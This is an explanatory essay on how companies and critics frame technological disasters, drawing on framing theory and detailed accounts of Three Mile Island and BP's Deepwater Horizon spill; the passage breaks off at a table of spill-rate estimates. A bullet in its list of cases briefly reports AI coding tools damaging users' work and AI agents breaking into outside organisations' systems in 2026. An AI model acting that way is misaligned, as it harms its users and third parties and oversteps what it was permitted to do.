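# How Companies and Their Critics Contest the Meaning of Technological Disasters, from Three Mile Island to AI Incidents

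## What is disputed after a technological disaster

A technological disaster is serious harm caused by the failure or use of a human-made system, such as a reactor, oil rig, chemical plant or piece of software, rather than by a natural hazard alone. People tend to agree fairly soon that something went wrong, but they keep arguing, sometimes for decades, about how much harm it did, who or what caused it, and what should change. The two sides are the company that owned or ran the system and the advocates, a term used here for victims, campaign groups, independent experts, and officials who press for wider responsibility or stricter rules.

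On the night of 2–3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, escaped from Union Carbide India Limited's pesticide plant in Bhopal (Ayres and Rohatgi 1987, *Bhopal*). The American parent company, Union Carbide, later argued that a saboteur had caused the leak. CrimeTalk's *Flowers at the altar of profit and power*, which is hostile to the company, traces the fullest version of this account to a paper that the consultant Ashok Kalelkar gave at a London conference in May 1988. Many safety scientists think poor operating conditions, a bad safety culture and deficiencies in the plant's design mattered more. *What Caused the Bhopal Disaster?*, a paper in the philosophy of science, examines this disagreement.

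In the first account the company is the victim of a crime, while in the second it ran a plant so unsafe that a catastrophe was likely. Both could be partly right, since a saboteur may do far more damage in a badly run plant than in a well-run one. But they can't both be right about the main cause, which strongly affects who pays, who is blamed and what is reformed.

### Frames and counterframes

Communication scholars would call each of these versions a frame. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as essentially a matter of selection and salience, a definition that many later studies adopted. A speaker selects some aspects of an event and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable than the rest. In doing so, the speaker can define the problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgment and suggest a remedy. One sentence may do several of these things, and a frame need not contain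 all four.

In the sabotage account of Bhopal, the problem was a crime and the cause was one saboteur. That person is to blame, and the obvious remedy is better security. In the safety scientists' account, the problem was a dangerous plant and the cause was how the company designed and ran it. The blame then shifts to managers, and the remedy applies to every other plant of the same kind.

What speakers leave out can matter as much as what they include. Entman illustrates this with an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people. The second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72 percent chose the first. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same programmes in terms of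 deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. The second carried a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. With this wording, only 22 percent chose the first.

Nobody in that experiment told the subjects anything false. After a disaster, a statement from a company or a campaigner can also be accurate in every sentence and still leave readers with a poor idea of what happened. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text doesn't prove that it influenced anyone, because readers bring beliefs of their own. Someone who already distrusts the chemical industry, for example, will read a company's press release with suspicion.

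A framing contest is a public struggle between actors who promote rival frames of the same event. A counterframe is a frame meant to displace an existing one, and after a disaster it usually comes from the company's critics. To displace the company's frame, critics need to offer an explanation of their own, because scattered objections leave readers with only the company's. Entman distinguishes news that includes scattered opposing facts from news that challenges the dominant frame, and thinks journalists often produce the first while believing they have been balanced.

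### Four kinds of causal story

Of Entman's four parts, the cause is usually the most disputed. The standard vocabulary for it comes from the political scientist Deborah Stone. *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Stone, 1989) sorts explanations into four kinds of story, according to whether someone guided the action and whether someone intended the result. The examples below come from *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter on Stone's scheme.

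- Accidental: nobody guided the action and nobody wanted the result. A hurricane floods a town.
- Mechanical: people designed a machine, or trained other people, to produce certain results, and the harm came about through that go-between. In 2018 the state of Hawaii sent out a false missile alert by mistake, and officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the slow correction.
- Intentional: someone acted knowingly and the harm followed. Cigarette makers kept selling tobacco after they had evidence that it was harmful.
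- Inadvertent: someone acted on purpose but did not intend the harm. American lawmakers passed the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 to raise standards in schools, and teachers began teaching to the test.

Stone's inadvertent class also includes carelessness, so it is the one of the four used most often after an industrial disaster. Few people believe that a company intended to poison a city or melt down its own reactor. They more often dispute whether the harm was due to bad luck or neglect and, if it was neglect, who was responsible.

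Most explanations from companies and advocates are versions of these stories. Operator error, the claim that the people running a system at the time caused the failure, is an inadvertent story about junior staff. System failure is the claim that design, management, incentives or regulation made the failure likely whoever was at the controls. It is usually also an inadvertent story, but about people with more power, and it starts to become an intentional one if managers knew of the danger and carried on. A company that blames misuse concedes that someone may have meant harm, but says that person was a user who broke the product's rules or used it for an unintended purpose. A company that calls a failure an edge case, a rare situation outside normal use, comes close to telling an accidental story. It may fully admit the fault but resist the idea that the fault is evidence about the product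 in general.

### Significance, responsibility, policy

In *Crisis exploitation* (2009), the political scientists Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell use 15 cases to put these disputes into an order. The parties first dispute how significant the event is. Some treat it as an unfortunate incident with no wider meaning. Others see a serious threat to arrangements they consider basically sound and worth defending. A third group sees a chance to expose long-standing flaws in those arrangements.

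The next dispute is over responsibility. *From crisis to reform?* (Boin and 't Hart, 2022) describes a range that runs from leaders who point to outside forces such as weather, foreign powers, markets or dependence on technology, and stress that nobody could have seen the crisis coming, to critics who present the crisis as a symptom of earlier problems. The last dispute is over policy, between defenders of existing rules and people who want to change or scrap them.

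The order matters because winning an early dispute can make the later ones unnecessary. If the public accepts that an event was minor, hardly anyone asks who should answer for it, and a new law looks like an overreaction. If the public thinks the event was grave but blames a freak wave or a criminal, the company's managers can keep their jobs and the rules can stay the same. A company that wants nothing to change needs to win only one of the three disputes, while advocates generally have to win them all.

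Entman's article illustrates the narrowing with the American debate before the Gulf War. Politicians argued heatedly over whether to attack Iraq immediately or to impose sanctions first and probably attack later, but they had already settled what the problem was and who had caused it. They did not discuss negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as an option, so journalists did not treat it as news, and few people came to support it.

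Real disputes don't always follow the three steps so neatly. *Conclusions* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2008), the closing chapter of a book of case studies, mentions floods on the Elbe in Germany that set off no serious dispute over blame, yet the government founded a national civil protection agency. A dispute that looked closed can also reopen when investigators publish something new. The model also needs care when applied to companies, because it was built to explain what happens to governments and their policies. A company can't lose an election, but it can go bankrupt, and a court can make it hand over its emails.

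The kind of crisis also affects what people dispute most. Boin and colleagues describe some crises as incomprehensible, meaning that hardly anyone had imagined them, and after these people argue mainly about why nobody acted on earlier signs. After a mismanaged crisis, people argue about the response more than the cause. Agenda-setting crises expose weaknesses in a whole field of policy. Boin and colleagues cite Three Mile Island, which affected American energy policy, and Chernobyl as examples.

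The same chapter distinguishes between warnings that never reached an organisation's leaders and warnings that the leaders heard but did not act on, a distinction that applies easily to companies. Lower-ranking staff are blamed if people accept that the leaders never heard the warnings, but the whole organisation is in trouble if people believe the leaders heard them and did nothing, so a chief executive may prefer to appear ignorant.

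### Who takes part, and what they stand to lose

The Institute for PR's *Crisis management communications* lists three connected threats in a company crisis: to public safety, finances and reputation. BP faced the financial and reputational threats after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The spill also redefined the company's relations with customers, employees, local communities and governments, according to the research review *Crises and Crisis Management* (2017). The explanation of the cause can affect a company's finances too. Galison, a historian of science, observes that a billion dollars in liability coverage can depend largely on the explanation investigators settle on after an air crash.

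Contractors that built or maintained part of the system share the company's interest in a low estimate of the harm, but the two often disagree about the cause, since each saves money if the other is at fault. A trade association's other members can survive one company's disgrace, but they suffer if the public decides that the whole industry works the same way. The association therefore benefits if people see the failure as peculiar to one firm or site.

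A disaster may bring regulators new powers and a larger budget, but it may also bring accusations that they weren't paying attention. Officials can protect their agency by blaming only the company, or they can admit that the agency failed to act because it lacked legal authority or staff, in order to get more of both.

Victims want compensation, and often also punishment and an admission of fault. Their claims weaken if the harm was nobody's fault, or the fault of a third party with no money. Campaigners gain an audience for proposals they may have held for years, which gives them a motive to exaggerate how large or typical the event was. But if someone shows that they overstated the harm, they lose credibility they will need next time. Journalists gain readers from a dramatic conflict but lose standing if they print a false account. In the first days, they may depend on the company for technical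 facts that nobody else has.

Courts differ from the others because judges are not supposed to care who wins. Judges can still lose authority if they seem not to understand the engineering or if their judgment is overturned on appeal. Courts matter here mainly because of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. The other main places where Boin and colleagues find framing contests are newspapers, official inquiries and parliaments, and even heads of government could not count on controlling what happened there.

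### How to test a frame

Companies and advocates both select facts, so showing that one side did so proves very little. It is more useful to break each side's frame into individual claims and ask what evidence would count against each one.

Some claims are plainly factual. Investigators can use control-room logs, medical records and maintenance reports to establish whether a valve was open or how many people fell ill. Claims about rarity need a count, so a company that calls a failure an edge case should be able to say how many times it has happened, and in how many uses. When a company claims that nobody could have foreseen the event, investigators look for earlier warnings. In fairness to the company, Boin and colleagues note that reviews almost always turn up warnings, even after crises that took everyone by surprise, though these are often scattered and ambiguous. A specific warning that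 reached someone with the power to act is therefore strong evidence against the company's claim, while a vague memo proves little.

Causal claims are harder, because a disaster nearly always has several causes. *What Caused the Bhopal Disaster?* uses the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which a cause is roughly something one could change to change the outcome. Suppose a tired operator pressed the wrong button. The accident would not have happened that night if the operator had pressed the right one, and it would not have happened on any night, with any operator, if the designers had made the wrong button harmless. Both the operator's mistake and the design can therefore be causes. Which one counts as important depends on why someone is asking. A prosecutor wants to know whether the operator broke the law, while an engineer wants to find the change that will prevent the most accidents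 in future.

Readers can test whether an omission matters by restoring the missing fact and checking whether the conclusion still holds. For example, a company's claim that a contractor was to blame may not hold up once readers know who chose the contractor and approved its work, and the same may be true of advocates' claim that cost-cutting was to blame once readers know how much the company spent on the safety system that failed.

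Evidence alone can't settle moral judgments, though one can measure a company against the law or against safety rules it had published before the disaster. Entman doubted that anyone could tell which of several differently framed opinions was the public's real one, because politicians and citizens would first have to agree on which frame was the most accurate, fair and complete. That seems too pessimistic for disasters, because investigators can check accounts of a disaster against records such as a control-room log, and no similar record exists for opinion polls on a policy.

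### The main cases

- Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979, Pennsylvania, United States: part of the core of a nuclear reactor melted after the reactor lost cooling water.
- Bhopal, 2–3 December 1984, Madhya Pradesh, India: toxic gas from Union Carbide India's pesticide plant spread through the city and killed thousands of people.
- Chernobyl, 26 April 1986, Soviet Ukraine: a nuclear reactor exploded during a safety test and spread radioactive material across much of Europe.
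- Deepwater Horizon, 20 April 2010, Gulf of Mexico: a drilling rig working for BP exploded, killing 11 workers and starting an oil spill that lasted almost three months.
- Fukushima, 11 March 2011, Japan: an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to a nuclear plant of the Tokyo Electric Power Company, and three reactors melted down.
- Cambridge Analytica, March 2018, Britain and the United States: newspapers reported that a political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent.
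- Chatbot and coding-tool failures, 2025 and 2026, mostly involving American companies: chatbots gave users harmful or offensive answers, and coding tools damaged their users' work.
- Break-ins by AI agents, 2026, over the internet: AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions such as running code or using websites, broke into the computer systems of outside organisations.

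## The claim that no one died at Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months, but it killed nobody at the plant or in the towns around it. Defenders of nuclear power have repeated ever since that no one died. This is an argument about the accident's significance, the first of the disputes that Boin and colleagues describe. A company can make such an argument by narrowing what counts as harm, for instance by counting only physical injuries or only people outside the plant fence. It can also announce the total before anyone knows what has happened inside the plant.

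### What Metropolitan Edison told the public

The accident began at about 4 a.m. on Wednesday 28 March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open and the operators, misreading the situation, cut back the emergency cooling water. About half the core melted, though researchers discovered this only later. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) gives the fullest account of what Metropolitan Edison (Met Ed), the company that ran the plant, told the public. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored the book but did not control its conclusions.

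In its first statement, Met Ed said a malfunction would keep the reactor out of service for about a week, but the reactor never ran again. In a second statement, drafted at about 8.30 that morning, the company said there had been "no recordings of significant levels of radiation" and that it expected none outside the plant. By nine o'clock, radiation inside the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor, had reached about 6,000 rads an hour. A short exposure of 600 to 1,000 rads kills nearly everyone who receives it. The company may have meant only that levels outside the plant were low, but readers could not have known that.

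Met Ed's parent company, General Public Utilities, made a more candid statement that same morning. It announced that a small amount of radioactive gas had crossed the site boundary and said it didn't believe the public was in danger. One of its executives complained the next day that Met Ed had substantially played down the accident.

Pennsylvania's officials soon lost patience with Met Ed. Lieutenant Governor William Scranton told reporters in the morning that everything was under control, then learned that Met Ed was denying an off-site release that his own nuclear engineer had just announced. In the afternoon he met Jack Herbein, Met Ed's vice president for generation, and complained that the company had vented steam without telling the state. Scranton then told the press that the situation was "more complex than the company first led us to believe". The governor's press secretary recalled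 that from that meeting on, the state had "virtually nothing to do with Met Ed".

Some of the officials' complaints were mistaken. The engineer's announcement was wrong when he made it, although state teams detected slightly raised radiation as far away as Harrisburg later that day. The radiation came from gas leaking from another building, not from the steam. Herbein either didn't know that the steam was clean or explained it badly.

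On Thursday Herbein told more than a hundred journalists that at most 1 percent of the fuel had been damaged. "We didn't injure anybody through this accident, we didn't overexpose anybody," he said. That day, according to PA Post, he also acknowledged that fuel could fail but ruled out "the hypothetical accident that you hear about".

The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, gave Congress the same 1 percent estimate that day, so the figure isn't proof of dishonesty. But Hendrie also called the accident the most serious ever at a commercial nuclear plant, and said that nobody should take even the low releases casually. Met Ed's president, Walter Creitz, meanwhile told television viewers that he had no doubt the reactor would operate again. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, asked how the company could promise to keep the plant under control when it didn't know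 which equipment had failed, and Creitz repeated his assurances. That evening a sample of the reactor's cooling water read 1,000 rads an hour, which pointed to much worse damage.

People disputed for years whether Met Ed had knowingly withheld information. Harpster, Moseley and colleagues reopened the question for the NRC in March 1980 in *Investigation into Information Flow During the Accident at Three Mile Island*. In December 1984 a local campaign group, Three Mile Island Alert, was still submitting evidence on it, this time testimony from a former NRC investigator (Gamble, 1984, *Modified Prefiled Testimony of David H. Gamble*).

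The company's reputation depended on how it treated customers and employees as well as on radiation readings. The Sentinel's *Med – Ed: Cold, hard, uncaring* (1979), a furious piece in a Pennsylvania newspaper nine days after the accident, attacked company officials for telling Congress that customers rather than shareholders should bear the costs. It also reported that Met Ed had refused to pay pregnant employees who stayed away from the plant.

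### The industry's campaign

Other nuclear companies had reason to worry that the public would judge them all by Met Ed. In *Corporate Rhetoric of the Atomic Power Industry After Three Mile Island*, Dionisopoulos studied their response from March 1979 to November 1980 and found a unified effort to "resell" nuclear energy. He concluded that the industry behaved like a political actor and sought "definitional control" by offering the public its own account of what had happened at the plant and why the country needed nuclear power. Its tactics included newspaper advertisements, spokespersons and pseudo-events, which are events staged so that journalists will report them.

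Dionisopoulos analyses this rhetoric as combining purification and transcendence. In rhetorical theory, purification means shedding guilt, for example by correcting a fault or blaming it on someone or something else. Transcendence means shifting the argument to a larger good, so that a damaged reactor in Pennsylvania seems minor compared with the nation's need for electricity.

*Nuclear snow job*, a hostile article by Feeney in the magazine *Power Line*, complains that the industry budgeted large sums to play down the accident and that utilities passed the cost on to their customers. The funders it lists include Babcock and Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, the engineering firm Bechtel, the Electric Power Research Institute, the trade association Atomic Industrial Forum, and Nuclear Energy Women. If Feeney is right, the customers who helped pay for advertisements saying the plant was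 safe may have included people who had fled the area.

The no-deaths argument also came from outside the companies. Within ten days of the accident, Rusher (1979) complained in a syndicated column, *Nuclear plants safe, episode shows*, that the public couldn't discuss nuclear power calmly because it still pictured Hiroshima. A preface later added to a pro-nuclear book by Beckmann (1976) mocked the "Three Mile Island Grand Disaster" for its toll of "zero dead, zero injured, and zero diseased".

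The best-known version of the claim is an advertisement by the physicist Edward Teller, often called the father of the hydrogen bomb. It ran across two pages of the *Wall Street Journal* on 31 July 1979 under the title "I Was the Only Victim of Three-Mile Island". Today in Science History's *Three-Mile Island Quotes* preserves part of the text. Teller, who was 71, wrote that he had a heart attack after working 20-hour days in Washington to rebut the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the actress Jane Fonda. He said the reactor had not harmed him: "It was Jane Fonda. Reactors are not dangerous." Fonda had starred in *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown that opened 12 days before the accident.

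Teller's joke makes a serious argument that the critics' alarm was the real hazard. He concedes one casualty and blames the critics for it. NZPA-Reuter's *'Jane Fonda caused my heart attack'* reported that Dresser Industries, a Dallas manufacturer of machinery for the oil and coal industries, had paid about $27,400 for the advertising space because it wanted to spread Teller's views. Dresser had also made the relief valve that stuck open. A reader who knew that would still have to judge Teller's claim about reactors on the evidence, but would hardly have mistaken the advertisement for a disinterested scientist's opinion.

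### From radiation dose to expected deaths

Any test of the claim has to start with the radiation dose people received. American studies usually measure dose in rem, a unit that reflects radiation's effect on the body, or in millirem, which are thousandths of a rem. People around Three Mile Island received about 100 millirem a year from natural sources. In May 1979 the Ad Hoc Population Dose Assessment Group, a team of scientists from three federal agencies, estimated that the accident had given no member of the public more than 100 millirem, and that the average dose within 50 miles was about 1.5 millirem.

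Plant workers received higher doses. The Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that three of them had received about 3 to 4 rem, above the quarterly limit of 3 rem. Those doses are far below the level that causes radiation sickness, but they mean Herbein's assurance about overexposure was not true of the accident as a whole.

A collective dose is the sum of everybody's individual doses. About 2.16 million people lived within 50 miles, and the federal group's central estimate for them was 3,300 person-rem, with separate methods giving results from 1,600 to 5,300. The other number needed is the risk of fatal cancer for each unit of dose. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most national regulators follow, now uses roughly 5 percent per sievert. Since a sievert is 100 rem, that is 0.0005 deaths per person-rem:

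3,300 person-rem × 0.0005 deaths per person-rem = 1.65 deaths

The dose estimates imply from 0.8 to about 2.7 deaths. The federal group used a lower risk figure in 1979 and expected about one death. It also expected some 325,000 people in the same population to die of cancer from other causes. Chance alone could change that number by several hundred, so nobody could detect one or two additional deaths in the statistics.

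The calculation assumes the linear no-threshold model, in which risk rises in proportion to dose from zero upwards, so a thousand people who each receive 1 millirem face the same total risk as one person who receives 1 rem. The expected number of deaths among the public is zero if there is a safe threshold above 100 millirem, and higher than the model predicts if small doses do more damage than it assumes. Regulators use the model because it is simple and cautious, and because good evidence about such low doses is very hard to get. The International Commission advises against using it to predict deaths from tiny doses spread over large populations.

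The claim that no one died is well supported if it means that nobody died of acute radiation and no doctor can identify a victim. But the evidence doesn't show that the radiation never caused a death and never will, because the official estimates are compatible with either no deaths or one or two that nobody will ever identify. Even two deaths would be very few for an industrial accident, and supporters of nuclear power could have said so without claiming there were none.

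### What the cancer studies found

All of this depends on the official dose estimates being roughly right. One monitor on the plant's ventilation stack went off its scale early in the accident. Walker considers the other instruments reasonably reliable, but some residents never believed the estimates. Epidemiologists tried to answer the question by looking for cancers instead.

Hatch and colleagues (1990), in *Cancer near the Three Mile Island Nuclear Plant*, studied the 159,684 people who lived within ten miles. They divided the area into 69 tracts and used a model of wind and terrain to estimate how much of the release had reached each one. They found 5,493 cancers in hospital records from 1975 to 1985. If radiation had caused some of them, rates should have risen most after 1979 in the tracts under the plume. Adult leukaemia showed no such pattern, nor did childhood cancers as a group,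 but the risks of lung cancer and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma were higher in the more exposed tracts. The researchers were not convinced that radiation was the reason, partly because these were not the cancers they expected to appear first and partly because they could adjust for smoking only indirectly.

A year later the same team reported that cancer rates had risen near the plant in 1982 and 1983 and then fallen back. Modelled radiation didn't account for the rise. The team suggested that worried residents might have seen their doctors more often, so more existing cancers were found. It also raised the possibility that stress had played a part.

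Wing and colleagues (1997), in *A Reevaluation of Cancer Incidence near the Three Mile Island Nuclear Plant*, analysed the same tracts and cancers and reached the opposite conclusion. After they adjusted for social class and for differences between the tracts before the accident, and allowed two years for cancers to develop, cancer incidence rose with estimated dose. The relationship was clearest for lung cancer, with an estimate almost three times its standard error, and weaker for leukaemia, with an estimate just under twice its standard error.

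The two teams disagreed more about their starting assumptions than about statistics. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, puts the average dose within ten miles at 8 millirem. Multiplied by the population Hatch studied, that comes to about 1,300 person-rem, or well under one expected death. No study of 5,493 cancers could detect that. If the effect Wing found was real, the official dose estimates were therefore far too low. Wing accepted this and pointed to residents who had reported hair loss, reddened skin and a metallic taste during the accident, all possible signs of a high dose. Hatch's team thought something other than radiation was much more likely to explain the pattern. Doses high enough to cause those symptoms should have registered on the instruments around the plant, and radiation-induced lung cancer usually takes longer than a few years to appear. Wing had worked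 for lawyers representing residents, which is a reason to check the analysis but doesn't make it wrong.

A third group of researchers followed individual residents instead of using hospital records. The Pennsylvania health department had interviewed people living within five miles soon after the accident, and *Mortality among the Residents of the Three Mile Island Accident Area* (Talbott et al., 2000) traced deaths among 32,135 of them up to 1992. The researchers compared these deaths with the rate expected from the local population, which they set at 100. Overall mortality was higher, at 109 for men and 118 for women, mostly because of heart disease, but the excess disappeared after they adjusted for other risk factors. Cancer deaths were almost exactly as expected, at 100 for men and 101 for women.

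In 2003 Talbott's team extended the study to 1998 and again found nothing unusual in overall cancer mortality. But men with higher estimated doses were about two and a half times as likely to die of cancers of the blood and lymphatic system as men with the lowest doses, although the test for a steady trend was not statistically significant. Breast cancer risk in women also rose slightly with dose. The team saw no consistent evidence that the release had affected mortality, but would not definitively rule out a link for those cancers. When researchers test many kinds of cancer, a few will look alarming by chance. Together, the studies make a large number of radiation deaths very unlikely, but a small number remains possible.

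### Distress and evacuation

The easiest harm to demonstrate is psychological, which a death count leaves out. The Kemeny Commission considered mental stress the accident's main health effect and thought it short-lived for most people. Later research found that it lasted longer for some. Evelyn Bromet and colleagues found that mothers of young children near the plant had more anxiety and depression in the year after the accident than similar mothers elsewhere. More than a year after the accident, Andrew Baum and colleagues compared residents with people who lived near an undamaged nuclear plant, a coal plant or no plant. The Three Mile Island residents reported more symptoms, did worse on tasks that required concentration and had higher levels of stress hormones in their urine.

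The evacuation disrupted many more lives. On Friday 30 March Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and about 3,500 of them did. But according to Walker, about 144,000 people within 15 miles left at some point during the crisis. Thornburgh had resisted a general order because, as he later said, even well-planned mass evacuations "can kill and injure people".

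Teller would have blamed this distress on Fonda, and critics did cause some of it. Ernest Sternglass was a radiological physicist whose earlier claims about radiation deaths had drawn sharp criticism from experts on both sides of the nuclear debate. He flew into Harrisburg on the Thursday, accused Met Ed and the government of a cover-up, and advised pregnant women and young children to leave. A radio station repeated his advice in terms that sounded official, and frightened callers jammed its lines.

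Officials also caused much of the fear. On Friday morning NRC staff heard of a reading of 1,200 millirem an hour, didn't realise that someone had taken it directly above the plant's stack, and recommended an evacuation that the state's radiation experts thought absurd. By then residents had heard two days of reassurance from Met Ed and watched the state contradict it. No study has managed to divide the blame for their fear between the company, the regulator, the activists and the film. The fear was still a consequence of the accident, and it was worse because nobody could give people reliable information.

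### How close it came, and whom to trust

Many critics answered that the important questions were how much worse the accident might have been and whether people could trust the company that ran the plant. They could argue this without showing that anyone had died. The Nation's *March 28, 1979* (2015) quotes an April 1979 article in which McKinley Olson condemned "a technology that could not tolerate, nor contain, a major accident".

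Thornburgh's advice to pregnant women shows the difference between the two ways of judging the event. He had publicly rejected almost the same advice from Sternglass a day earlier. Thornburgh and Hendrie were worried about what might follow, though neither had come to believe that the radiation already released was dangerous. "We really don't know what is going on," Hendrie told the governor. That afternoon he put the chance of a major release at about 5 percent and the chance of a meltdown at perhaps 1 percent. Half the core had melted two days earlier, so his estimates are better evidence of how little the regulator knew than of how close the disaster was.

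When engineers opened the reactor, they found evidence that both sides could use. Around 20 tonnes of molten material had run to the bottom of the steel vessel around the core, but the vessel and the containment building held. Supporters saw this as a severe test that the design had passed, and Olson's claim that the technology couldn't contain a major accident was wrong in this instance. Critics could reply that nobody in the control room knew the core was melting, and that a plant is not safe just because its last barriers worked once. That reply is fair, but it doesn't establish how likely a breach was, and one accident is very little evidence on that question.

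The argument about trust had firmer evidence, and the regulator partly accepted it. Three Mile Island had a second, undamaged reactor of similar design, Unit 1. In August 1979 the NRC said it lacked "reasonable assurance" that the same licensee could run Unit 1 without endangering the public, and it listed the company's managerial capability among the unresolved issues. Unit 1 did not restart until October 1985, and keeping it shut did not require proof that the accident had killed anyone.

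### Which frames the news adopted

Television gave both sides a large audience. Bowdoin College's *TMI in Media* cites the sociologist Allan Mazur's figure that the accident took up nearly 40 percent of the evening news in its first week. Mazur found the reporting generally accurate and traced most of the factual errors to government and company sources. His findings weaken the industry's complaint that journalists had invented the crisis, although accurate reports can still favor a particular interpretation.

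The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani set out to identify those frames in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989). They analysed television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated columns from 1945 onwards, concentrating on moments when events had pushed nuclear power into the news. They sorted what they found into "packages". A package has a frame at its centre, surrounded by the metaphors, slogans and images that people use to express it, and it can absorb new events without changing its central idea. They identified seven:

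- Progress: nuclear power is a step forward for society, and its opponents are afraid of change.
- Energy independence: the country needs nuclear power so that foreign oil producers can't hold it to ransom.
- Soft paths: society should use less energy and get it from gentler sources such as the sun.
- Public accountability: the trouble lies with profit-seeking companies that the public can't control and officials who protect them.
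- Not cost effective: nuclear power is a bad investment.
- Runaway: people have released something that they don't understand and can no longer control.
- Devil's bargain: the benefits are real, and so is the terrible price that may come due.

The claim that no one died belongs to the progress package, in which an accident that kills nobody is proof that the safety systems work. For twenty years after the war, that package had hardly any competition. When fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, also without killing anyone, the national media barely covered it. By 1979 the anti-nuclear movement had spent years supplying journalists with alternatives. Gamson and Modigliani found that two other packages, public accountability and runaway, became prominent in the coverage of Three Mile Island, while progress survived as one package among several. Met Ed's changing statements suited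 public accountability well because they looked like proof that a nuclear company would not tell the truth. Cartoonists especially liked the gallows humour of runaway. Neither package depends on anyone having died, so evidence that the radiation doses were tiny did little to weaken them.

Olds's *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island* applies a similar method to three decades of opponents' rhetoric and concludes that this rhetoric relies on the unknown. Much was unknown in the early days of the accident, so a company in Met Ed's position might have done better to admit what it didn't know, because each confident statement that later proved wrong gave critics more material.

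Gamson and Modigliani did not treat coverage as a direct measure of public belief, since audiences also draw on their own experience and on conversations with others. Framing also doesn't fully explain the industry's later troubles, because American utilities had been cancelling reactor orders since the mid-1970s because of cost and weak demand. But the campaign to redefine the accident didn't achieve what the industry hoped. In *Nukespeak*, Hilgartner, Bell and O'Connor (2012), who are critics of the industry, judge that none of its publicity drives in the 1980s rescued it, and that Three Mile Island was just beginning to fade from memory when Chernobyl exploded in 1986. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* adds that few news reports on Chernobyl mentioned the American industry's comparative safety record, so the public accountability and runaway frames went largely unchallenged.

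## How BP shared out responsibility for the Deepwater Horizon spill

Metropolitan Edison ran Three Mile Island with its own staff, so it was clear which company had to answer for the accident. Responsibility is harder to assign in offshore drilling, where an oil company leases a piece of seabed and plans the well, then hires other firms to supply the rig, crew, cement and safety equipment. After an accident, being responsible can mean having made the decisions, done the work, owned the equipment or agreed in a contract to cover the losses, and each firm tends to use the definition that suits it.

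### Who did what on the Macondo well

On the evening of 20 April 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon were closing up BP's Macondo well, 48 miles from the nearest shore, so that BP could return later to produce oil from it. Gas came up the well and exploded. Four companies matter most in the argument that followed:

- BP held 65 percent of the lease and operated it. It led the design of the well and had its own supervisors on the rig. Two partners, Anadarko and MOEX, held the rest.
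- Transocean owned and ran the rig, which had worked for BP for about nine years and drilled some 30 wells.
- Halliburton supplied the cement that should have sealed the bottom of the well.
- Cameron made the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that should close a well in an emergency. It belonged to Transocean.

On 11 May, with oil still flowing, executives of BP, Transocean and Halliburton appeared before the Senate's energy committee. Lamar McKay, the chairman of BP America, testified that Transocean "had responsibility for the safety of drilling operations" and pointed to the failed blowout preventer (CNNMoney, 2010). Transocean answered that BP was in charge and that Halliburton had done the cementing badly. Halliburton said it had only followed BP's plan. According to MPR News' *Blame game begins in wake of Gulf oil spill* (2010), all three admitted that investigators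 hadn't yet established the cause.

BP had been making McKay's argument for two weeks. Its chief executive, Tony Hayward, had told CNN, "It is their rig, their equipment, their people." CBS News' *Gulf Oil Spill* mocked the remark as an attempt to protect the company's image. In early May he told the BBC, "This was not our accident," but he also promised that BP would clean up the oil. Rowell's *BP*, an article for the campaign group Oil Change International, described the denial and the promise as parts of one public relations strategy.

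The messages were also legally compatible. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the holder of an offshore lease must pay to clean up a spill regardless of fault, so BP conceded little by accepting that duty. It conceded more by promising to ignore the act's $75 million limit on damages. Hayward was right that Transocean owned the rig, but he left out that the gas had come from BP's well, which BP's engineers had planned and its supervisors were helping to close. Transocean's ownership of the rig therefore doesn't show that the accident wasn't BP's.

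Hayward also disputed the seriousness of the spill. In mid-May he told the *Guardian* that the Gulf of Mexico was "a very big ocean" and that the amount of oil and dispersant going into it was "tiny" by comparison. He was right about the proportion, since the Gulf holds about 2.4 million cubic kilometres of water and all the oil that escaped would make up less than one part in a billion of it. But that gave no reason to think the fish were safe, because oil doesn't mix evenly through a sea. Some washed into marshes and onto beaches, and McNutt, Camilli and colleagues (2012), in *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill*, concluded that just over 2 million barrels stayed in the deep water. PBS News' *Marine life dramatically declined in Gulf of Mexico* (2026) covers a study that found far fewer fish in the deeper Gulf in the years after the spill, though the timing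 alone doesn't prove that oil was the cause.

### How much oil was escaping

BP controlled the robot submarines that inspected the wreckage, so for three weeks it held most of the evidence about how fast the oil was coming out. In the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a draft working paper from October 2010, staff of this presidential inquiry traced how the official figure rose:

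| Date in 2010 | Official estimate (barrels of oil a day) |
|---|---|
| 24 April | up to 1,000 |
| 28 April | 5,000 |
| 27 May | 12,000 to 25,000 |
| 10 June | 20,000 to 40,000 |
| 15 June | 35,000 to 60,000 |
| 2 August | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 |

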